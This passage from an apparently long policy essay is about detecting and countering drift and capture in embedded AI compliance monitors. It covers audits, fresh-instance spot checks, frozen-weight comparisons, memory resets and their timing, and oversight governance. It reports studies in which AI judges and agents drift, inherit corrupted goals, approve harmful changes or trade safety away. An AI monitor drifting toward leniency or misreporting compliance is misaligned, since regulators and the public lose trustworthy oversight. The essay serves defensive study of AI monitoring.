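Mistral's newer version failed differently, giving 93% of ordinary proposals the same score even though it wrote specific comments on each one and could list their defects. An official who read a few of its comments might have thought it was working well. A compliance monitor that failed this way would write a detailed, well-written analysis of every file but reach the same verdict each time.

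Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls to tell these failures apart. It checks first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking of cases has changed by more than the judge's ordinary variation, and finally whether all scores have moved up or down. If all scores have moved together, the agency can correct them with a formula. If the ranking has changed, the cases must be judged again, and if the scores have bunched together, the judge should not be used. The audit's diagnoses fit two later pairs of models, but its proposed thresholds still need field testing.

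### Sending the same case to a fresh instance

Anchors cover only the problems the agency thought of when it wrote them. A spot check uses the plant's current files instead. The agency sends the same file to the embedded monitor and to a fresh instance, and a third party settles any disagreement. The third party should have access to evidence from outside the plant, such as vendors' stock records, and should not know which instance gave which verdict.

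If the two instances differ on a share *d* of cases, the chance of seeing at least one difference in *n* randomly chosen cases is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

At *d* = 10%, 29 cases give a 95% chance. At 5% the agency needs 59 cases, and at 2% it needs 149.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) made this kind of comparison with twelve models, which answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each model judged the same item in an empty conversation and after a series of earlier items, most of which had received the same answer. The earlier answers pulled the new verdict toward them by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large on items the model had wavered on when judging them alone. Five earlier answers had as much influence as fifty.

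These were answers in a single conversation, not notes from months of service, so the result doesn't show how large the effect would be in an embedded monitor. It does suggest that the agency should choose many of its spot checks from borderline files. But the agency also needs some randomly chosen files to estimate how often the instances differ overall.

### Separating memory from chance

A single disagreement is weak evidence that the monitor has changed, because a model may disagree with itself when it judges the same case again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of closely matched answers, fifty times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. A majority vote needed eleven runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the fifty-run verdict.

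Newer models can be much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Two runs of that judge would still disagree on about 4% of cases, so a spot check of 29 cases would turn up at least one disagreement about 70% of the time even if the monitor's memory had no effect.

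The direction of the disagreements is more informative. If memory makes no difference, each instance is equally likely to be the more lenient one when they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 12 of 120 files, and the embedded monitor clears the order in 11 of those 12. Chance alone would make the embedded monitor the more lenient one in at least 11 of the 12 only about 0.3% of the time. The agency can also run both instances several times on each disputed file and compare their majority verdicts.

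Repeated runs measure a judge's consistency, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it judged the same pairs of answers again. But on one benchmark, it changed 37% of its verdicts when the two answers appeared in the opposite order. A captured monitor could accept unsupported statements just as consistently across repeated runs.

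### What the fresh instance does not know

The fresh instance may also disagree because it lacks information it needs. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), AI assistants gave a materially different answer in an estimated 44.7% of cases when they received only the last message of a conversation rather than all of it. At the plant, a fresh instance might report a violation because it doesn't know that a vendor's certificate is filed under the parent company's name.

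The agency can reduce this problem by keeping a short file of facts about the plant that the agency has checked itself, and giving that file to the fresh instance. If the disagreement disappears, the monitor's memory was probably supplying a legitimate fact. If it remains, the cause is more likely to be in the unchecked notes, such as "accept exceptions on this basis." The plant should not write the file, because the plant's framing could then reach the fresh instance too.

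There is some evidence that starting fresh improves a check. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a second review for planted errors worked better in a new session than in the same one. The experiment used one model and artificial documents, and it tested the model's review of its own work, not of an organization's conduct.

Agreement between the instances is harder to interpret than disagreement. They read the same file, so a false vendor log could mislead both. The third party should therefore also check some randomly chosen files on which the instances agree.

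### When both copies have changed

The two instances also share the same weights, so a spot check misses any changes that both have picked up from fine-tuning on the plant's rulings. To detect them, the agency needs a judge whose weights have not changed.

The most direct choice is a frozen copy of the version that the agency approved. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for a regulator who has certified a model and wants to know whether the one in use still behaves the same way. The test sends the same prompts to both versions and scores the answers. Like Li's method, it bets on a difference, but a small neural network learns how to bet from earlier scores. The test can therefore detect changes in the spread of the scores as well as in their average, and it needs no human labels.

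The test also lets the regulator tolerate small changes. It divides the winnings on each prompt by exp(*ε*), where *ε* sets how much change is acceptable. Setting *ε* to 0.02 takes about 2% of the tester's money on every prompt, so betting on a tiny difference is not profitable.

Richter and colleagues tried the strict version of the test, with no tolerance, on three small models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. With up to 2,000 answers per test, the method detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 nearly 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%. They measured toxic language, which an automatic scorer can rate. A change in a monitor could be harder to detect if it only meant a few more cleared orders among hundreds of correct verdicts.

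The agency can find out where a shift came from by testing the old and new weights, each with and without the plant's memory. In this invented example, four copies judge the same 200 anchors, all real violations.

| Share of violations wrongly cleared | Without the plant's memory | With the plant's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 4% | 12% |
| Current weights | 10% | 21% |

The new weights alone add 6 percentage points, and the memory alone adds 8. Together they add 17, 3 more than the sum. The extra 3 points may be because fine-tuning has made the model rely more on its notes, but with 200 anchors they could easily be chance. An ordinary fresh-instance check compares only the two figures in the bottom row, so it would reveal the effect of the memory but not of the weights.

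This comes close to the causal evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for, but a change the supplier made for all its customers could have made the new weights more lenient. Comparing them with copies fine-tuned without the plant's rulings would help show whether it did. The frozen version also still has any faults it had on the first day, and the supplier may not keep it. Zhang and Yang caution that even a dated model version accessed through a supplier's interface is not guaranteed to have unchanged weights. The agency should therefore hold its own copy, or have someone independent of the supplier hold one.

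### Asking a different model

A model from another developer has not learned from the plant's rulings, and it may not share the monitor's original faults. But models from different developers often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected.

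Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

*n*_eff = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. By the same formula, a monitor and one outside model would be worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem in a panel of ten judges, which was worth about 3.5, and changing the model family or the style of the prompt did not remove the shared errors. If the outside model agrees that an order complies, the agency should be only somewhat more confident that it does.

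Disagreement is ambiguous too, since the two models may have read the rule differently from the start. Yagubyan's two judges, both from OpenAI, agreed on only 76% of the questions. The agency should therefore record how often the outside model and the monitor disagree, and in which direction, before the monitor begins work at the plant. If the outside model is stricter on 8% of anchors at the start and on 20% a year later, the increase matters more than the 20%. This comparison works only if the outside model stays the same, so the agency would do best to choose an open-weight model and keep its own copy.

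## Rotation, memory resets and outside control of the monitor

Once the agency finds that its monitor has become too lenient, it can delete the monitor's notes, replace the monitor, or restore earlier weights or instructions. Each remedy changes only some of what determines the monitor's verdicts, so the wrong one can be expensive and leave the verdicts unchanged.

### What each remedy clears

| Remedy | Weights | Instructions | Memory | Evidence |
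|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory reset | Left | Left | Cleared | Left |
| New instance of the same model | Left | Left, if copied across | Cleared, unless it gets handover notes | Left |
| Different model | Replaced, perhaps with similar faults | Left, if copied across | Cleared, unless it reads the old notes | Left |
| Restored weights | Cleared of later training | Left | Left | Left |
| Restored instructions | Left | Cleared of later edits | Left, and may outweigh the instructions | Left |

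None of these remedies changes what the plant sends the monitor. If only 85 of the plant's 100 emergency orders reach the monitor, a replacement monitor will be as badly informed as the old one until the agency starts drawing orders at random from an outside list.

Sometimes the agency needs two remedies at once. In the earlier example of four copies, resetting the monitor's memory would cut the share of violations wrongly cleared from 21% to 10%, restoring its weights would cut it to 12%, and doing both would cut it to 4%.

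Rotating AI monitors changes less than rotating human inspectors. A new inspector brings different training, habits and experience, but a second copy of the same model has the same weights and receives the same instructions and evidence, so only the memory differs in v = f(W, I, M, E). Swapping in the copy therefore amounts to a memory reset, and the mixed evidence on rotating inspectors and audit partners is a poor guide to its effects. If two plants exchanged monitors that kept their memories, each monitor might notice oddities that its predecessor had stopped noticing, but it would also bring the other plant's precedents.

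A model from another developer is closer to a new inspector because it has not learned from this plant's rulings. However, Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent judges, which suggests that the new model would repeat many of the old monitor's mistakes.

Restoring the original instructions may achieve little if the old history stays in the context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that traded shares in a simulation. After each agent had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions but left the record of earlier steps in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Claude that reasons before answering mostly adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.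 An agency that restores its monitor's instructions should therefore reset the monitor's memory at the same time, or at least test whether it follows the restored instructions with its notes loaded.

### What a successor inherits

A new monitor starts with no information about the plant, so the old one may be asked to brief it. The old monitor could write, in good faith, "Emergency orders here are usually genuine. Buyers check stock by phone. Documentation is patchy but improving." This would give the successor the plant's framing on its first day. The successor might rely on that framing more than the old monitor did, because it has no early note about missing proof to weigh against it.

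Menon and colleagues also tested a handover from one model to another. Their agents had to maximize profit while messages in the simulation urged them to favor low-emission companies. The older model GPT-4o-mini drifted away from its goal, while the newer models almost always held to it for 30 steps. But when the newer models continued from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. Some reasoning models seemed to recognize the right goal but pursued it poorly, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

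A short test of whether models obey the system prompt would not have identified the vulnerable ones. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it was among those that inherited the drift.

In a longer version of the experiment, many models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. A new monitor might similarly judge new orders strictly while leaving its predecessor's clearances alone. To prevent this, the agency could have the new monitor judge a sample of old files without seeing the earlier verdicts.

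These were 2025 models that traded shares and read complete transcripts. A monitor would more likely receive a page of notes, which could influence it less. But a short summary can do harm by leaving things out, as happened in Chen's study when GLM-5.1 worked from another model's summaries.

The agency can avoid most of this by writing the briefing itself, from facts it has checked. It can also have the successor judge the plant's current files for a few weeks before reading any background on the plant. Audit firms often do the reverse, having the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one. The agency can run the old and new AI monitors at the same time, compare their verdicts, and give the successor site facts only when a disagreement shows that it needs them.

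### What a reset costs

A reset erases what the monitor had learned about the plant, such as that "E-7" means an emergency order or that one vendor's certificate is filed under its parent company's name. Until it learns these things again, it will report some honest purchases as violations and ask the staff many questions. The monitor is probably most dependent on the plant's explanations just after a reset, so resetting it to counter capture briefly gives the plant more influence.

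The monitor also forgets the plant's promises. Suppose the plant said in month 2 that it would start logging its calls to vendors, and never did. A monitor with a long memory can report the broken promise, but one that started last week will treat the promise as new if the plant repeats it.

The most serious loss may be the ability to notice slow change. Suppose the share of exceptions without proof of a stock check rises by 0.4 percentage points a week, as in the earlier example of a moving norm. After a year, it has gone from 10% to about 30%, and a monitor that starts then may take 30% as normal. During a 40-day term, the share rises by only another 2.3 points. At ten exceptions a week, the monitor would see about 57, and a share based on so few can easily be off by six points through chance alone. Each monitor in a series could therefore work carefully and still not notice that the plant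 was getting worse.

### How often to reset

The agency has to balance these costs against drift. Suppose each reset costs *L*, counted in wrong verdicts while the monitor relearns the site. Suppose also that drift adds *d* wrong verdicts per day to the daily loss, so that *t* days after a reset the monitor makes *dt* extra mistakes a day. If the agency resets it every *T* days, the drift loss rises from 0 to *dT* and averages *dT*/2. The average daily loss is then

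*L*/*T* + *dT*/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second one larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*L*/*d*)

With *L* = 8 and *d* = 0.01, the best interval is √1,600, or 40 days.

| Days between resets | Daily loss from relearning | Average daily loss from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
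| 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 365 | 0.02 | 1.83 | 1.85 |

The agency doesn't need precise numbers to choose a good interval. An interval half or twice the best one raises the loss by only 25%. Because the best interval depends on the square root of *d*, misjudging *d* by a factor of four would halve or double the interval and raise the loss by no more than 25%.

Relearning mostly causes the monitor to report orders wrongly, while drift mostly causes it to clear them wrongly. If the agency thinks a wrong clearance is four times as bad as a wrong report, it should count each wrong clearance as four mistakes. That raises *d* to 0.04 and shortens the best interval to 20 days.

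The formula assumes that drift keeps growing at a steady rate, which may be wrong. Dongre and colleagues found that drift within conversations tended to level off. If a monitor's drift rose by 0.01 a day and then stopped at 0.3 extra mistakes a day, the agency should never reset it, because with *L* = 8 any schedule of resets would lead to more than 0.3 extra mistakes a day on average. Drift might also arrive too fast for any practical schedule of resets. In Temkit's experiment, five earlier answers influenced a model as much as fifty did. If notes work the same way, most of the drift could happen within a week of each reset.

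Nobody seems to have measured *L*, *d* or the level at which drift stops for a monitor in long service. The values of 8 and 0.01 are illustrations. An agency could estimate *d* by running its anchor set every month on copies that carry the monitor's memory. It could estimate *L* by starting a fresh instance on live files and counting the extra mistakes that instance makes before it performs as well as an experienced monitor.

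The agency could instead reset the monitor only when its anchors trigger an alarm. This avoids unnecessary resets, but the anchors can miss drift on subjects nobody thought to include. It would be prudent to reset the monitor after every alarm and also after some maximum period without one.

### Fixed or random timing

If nobody at the plant reacts to the schedule, fixed intervals are best. Random intervals with the same average length include some long ones, which add disproportionately to the total loss because the loss keeps growing until the next reset. Suppose the agency reset the monitor with the same small probability every day, so that intervals averaged 40 days but varied widely. With the values above, the average daily loss would be about 0.6, compared with 0.4 for fixed intervals.

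But the plant's staff may adapt to resets and rotation. A buyer who expects a reset on Friday could submit a doubtful order on Thursday, when the monitor is most lenient, or wait until Monday, when it will have forgotten the plant's broken promises. Managers could also prepare a friendly introduction to the site for a new monitor's first day.

*FlipIt*, a game devised by computer security researchers, shows how much this depends on what the other side knows. A defender and an attacker compete for a resource such as a password. Either can seize it at any time, but each move lowers the player's score, and neither finds out who holds the resource until making a move. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) prove that if the attacker learns nothing during play, moving at fixed intervals from a random starting point beats any other way of choosing intervals independently at the same average rate.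 If the attacker learns when the defender last moved, fixed intervals work badly, because the attacker can seize the resource right after each of the defender's moves and keep it until the next. Suitably random intervals make that knowledge useless. In simulations, the defender did even better by waiting a fixed time plus a random time before each move.

The plant would almost certainly know when the agency had reset its monitor, because the monitor would no longer know what "E-7" means and would have to ask. *FlipIt* is a loose fit in other respects, since its attacker takes control all at once and on purpose, whereas capture can be gradual and unintended.

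Economists have studied the related question of when an inspector should visit. In the model in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020), random visits are best for making a firm behave, since it can never relax, while scheduled visits are best for gathering information, since a visit soon after the last one reveals little. When a regulator wants both, the best policy is a fixed period without inspections, followed by random visits. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle) also favors random inspections when the work is mainly meant to prevent breakdowns, as most compliance work is.

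Inspectors arrive unannounced at American nursing homes, but 74% of visits come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that homes put less effort into care just after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. It estimates that making the timing unpredictable would save as many lives as carrying out 10% more inspections, but would leave regulators with 2.7% less information in an average week. The estimate comes from a model of how homes would respond, since no regulator has tried the policy on them.

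An experiment in Chile tested whether inspections work better when their timing is unpredictable. The government bans sales of hake, an overfished species, every September. Inspectors visited some street markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy the fish. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, found that unpredictable visits reduced the availability of hake by about 19 percentage points, while predictable visits had no detectable effect. Some vendors hid the fish in coolers, or put it on ice and claimed it was caught in August, before the ban. Both estimates are imprecise, so the true difference between the effects could be much smaller.

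Inspecting vendors twice a week also seemed to work less well than inspecting them once a week. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), a later version of the study, explains this with a model in which every visit teaches vendors more about the inspectors' weaknesses. Frequent resets could have a similar drawback if the plant's purchasing agents learned what a new monitor fails to ask.

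These studies concern inspectors' visits rather than their replacement, but they agree with *FlipIt* on a compromise that adds little to the agency's losses. Suppose the agency picks each interval between resets at random, from 20 to 60 days. If the plant isn't trying to exploit the schedule, then with *L* = 8 and *d* = 0.01 the average daily loss is about 0.42, only 4% more than with a reset every 40 days exactly. The plant also can't tell in which week the next reset will come.

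### Keeping the facts and dropping the interpretations

The agency could also reduce the loss from each reset. If a new monitor could start with the site's facts, *L* might fall from 8 to 2. The best interval would then be 20 days, and the average daily loss would halve to 0.2. At the extreme, the agency would use a fresh instance for every case and give it a factual record that nobody can alter. No private memory would build up, so the agency would no longer need to choose an interval.

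Lam and colleagues propose part of such a design. An agent would keep an editable memory for daily use and an append-only log of raw observations, whose entries software can't change or remove. The system would periodically rebuild the memory from the log. If each summary adds an error of at most *ε*, the total after *T* summaries could reach *Tε*. Rebuilding every *N* summaries keeps the total below roughly *Nε*, plus any error left by the rebuild. For a monitor that condenses its notes monthly, quarterly rebuilds would limit the total to roughly 3*ε* plus the rebuild error, compared with up to 24*ε* after two years without rebuilds.

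The proof assumes that rebuilding removes the accumulated error. But a model that rereads two years of the plant's explanations in the raw log might adopt the plant's framing again. Lam and colleagues also want software to reject new entries that contradict protected core facts, but "buyers here check stock by phone" contradicts none of them, so it would pass. They report no experiments.

Append-only storage doesn't separate facts from interpretations either. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that ran for 23 days with ten append-only stores, which let its operator trace any decision back to the records behind it. The stores held the agent's reflections on what had worked as well as facts and emails. In a monitor, the same design would permanently preserve an interpretation such as "accept exceptions on this basis". The agent's operator also kept the records, whereas an embedded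 monitor's records should be out of the plant's reach.

So someone has to decide which entries a fresh instance may read. Many of the pump-seal monitor's notes are easy to sort.

| Note | What it is | What the fresh instance gets |
|---|---|---|
| "Ordered March 3, needed March 6, vendor not certified" | A fact that outside records can confirm | The note |
| "The file contains no proof of a stock inquiry" | A fact that anyone can check in the file | The note |
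| "The manager stated that buyers had phoned the vendors" | A fact about what someone claimed | The note, with the manager's name and the date |
| "Buyers here check stock by phone" | The same claim, presented as a fact | Nothing |
| "Emergency order" | A judgment in the form of a label | The dates |
| "Complies, as in month 3" | An earlier verdict | Nothing |
| "Accept exceptions on this basis" | An instruction | Nothing |

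The agency should keep the withheld notes in a sealed archive, because a court hearing an appeal may need to know why the monitor decided as it did. Without its past verdicts, the monitor may judge identical files differently. But Yao and colleagues found that recorded decisions strongly influenced new ones, even when the recorded ones were wrong. If consistency matters, the agency can give the monitor a few precedents that the agency itself has ruled on.

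Choosing what to record is harder to make neutral. A log could contain only true statements and still be slanted if it always mentioned that a production line was about to stop and never mentioned when a certified vendor could have delivered. Framing includes the choice of which facts matter, so removing opinions does not remove it. Geng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Grok 4 still changed its answers after they blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question.

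It would help to have a fixed form listing what the agency wants to know about every order, including the date of any stock inquiry, who made it, and what proof exists. The recorder would have to fill in every field, even if the answer was "none." Free-form notes tend not to mention what is missing, and in this case the missing proof matters most. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes an AI role called the Examiner, which would list facts without judging them, because a model that has already reached a verdict selects facts that support it. Wahi has not tested the idea. An agency could test its own form by having two instances that have never worked at the plant fill it in from the same file. Fields where they often disagree probably call for interpretation.

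The form would also make slow change visible again. Ordinary software could calculate each quarter's share of exceptions that lacked proof and show the whole series to every new monitor, or directly to the agency, so no model would have to remember anything. But the form can't record problems its designers didn't anticipate, so the agency should keep the original files and occasionally have someone read a few from start to finish.

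Facts can therefore be separated from interpretations well enough to reduce the drawbacks of resets, but not completely. Whoever designs the form gains some of the influence that the monitor's memory used to have.

### Who controls the monitor

The plant could undo any of these remedies if it could choose its monitor, correct the monitor's notes or decide when to retrain it. The agency should therefore choose and pay the supplier and decide when to replace the monitor. The reforms that made auditors in Gujarat report more honestly included assigning them at random and paying them from a central fund. Because a monitor reads a great deal of confidential material, the plant should still be able to object to a supplier for a stated reason, such as the supplier also working for a competitor.

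The plant will sometimes find real errors in the monitor's memory. It should be able to submit a correction with evidence, which the agency checks and adds beside the original entry. Nobody, including the agency, should overwrite the original, because officials who wanted a conviction could also slant the monitor's notes, and the plant would need a complete history to contest that.

Disputed alarms need to be settled by someone with no stake in the answer. When anchors show that the monitor has become more lenient, the plant may reply that the monitor finally understands the site, and the supplier may blame chance. The agency has a stake too, since it may have closed a year of cases based on the monitor's reports. An outside panel could rule on the disputed files, as in a spot check. Until it rules, the agency could treat the monitor's clearances as provisional, so that honest orders go ahead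 but nobody can cite the clearances as precedents.

Retraining needs the strictest control, because it is hard to reverse. Wahi ran AI systems that improved other models' instructions for contract and compliance review, and describes a design in which no component can both propose a change and apply it. One AI drafts the change, another grades it, and a coordinating agent applies it only if it also passes mechanical checks, which the grader cannot overrule. The coordinator then measures the results and reverses any change that made them worse. The grader had approved six of the 13 changes that were automatically rejected or reversed. One of these had cut the pass rate on a set of test cases from 88.9% to 33.3%. In another case, the system deleted correct compliance rules to match a wrong label. These observations come from one model family and mostly small test sets, but they show that a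 plausible description of a change is a poor guide to its effects.

In the same way, an agency should not approve new weights based on the supplier's description. It could run the new version on anchors the supplier has never seen and reject it automatically if it wrongly clears more violations than the version in use. It should also limit the number of attempts. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a supplier that submits seven slightly different ones has a better than even chance of getting one through.

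### Putting one person in charge

When an agency, a supplier, a contractor and a panel are all involved, each may assume that another is watching the monitor. Groups of AI agents show a similar weakness. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs low, but it could not do both. Teams usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent.

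The agents did not reliably close the gap by reviewing one another's work, even when told to look for safety problems, or by using a group chat. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it, helped more. Across the five Claude models in the study, teams with a safety lead caught an estimated 26 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams, although the effect was uneven on two of the models. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and made it more reliable.

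The teams failed mainly because nobody took responsibility for the whole. They tested the finished software less often than a single agent did, and were less likely to fix a harm once they had found it. On the sepsis task, these differences accounted for most of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker on a second task, building a news recommender. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, the researchers placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation. With Claude Opus 4.1, the team then scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

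None of these leads was an outside body or had served with its team for long, so the study did not test whether a lead would resist capture. It does suggest that an agency should not rely on several monitors criticizing one another. A named official should be accountable for whether the monitor is still sound, and should have the authority to suspend it and a written standard for doing so. The testers who felt that something was off about the GPT-4o update had no such authority, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

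Naming one official also leaves the plant with only one person to win over. That official should see the test results and disputed files but have no regular contact with the plant's managers, and should serve only a few years. A court or legislature should be able to read the log of resets, edits and retraining decisions without asking the official for it.
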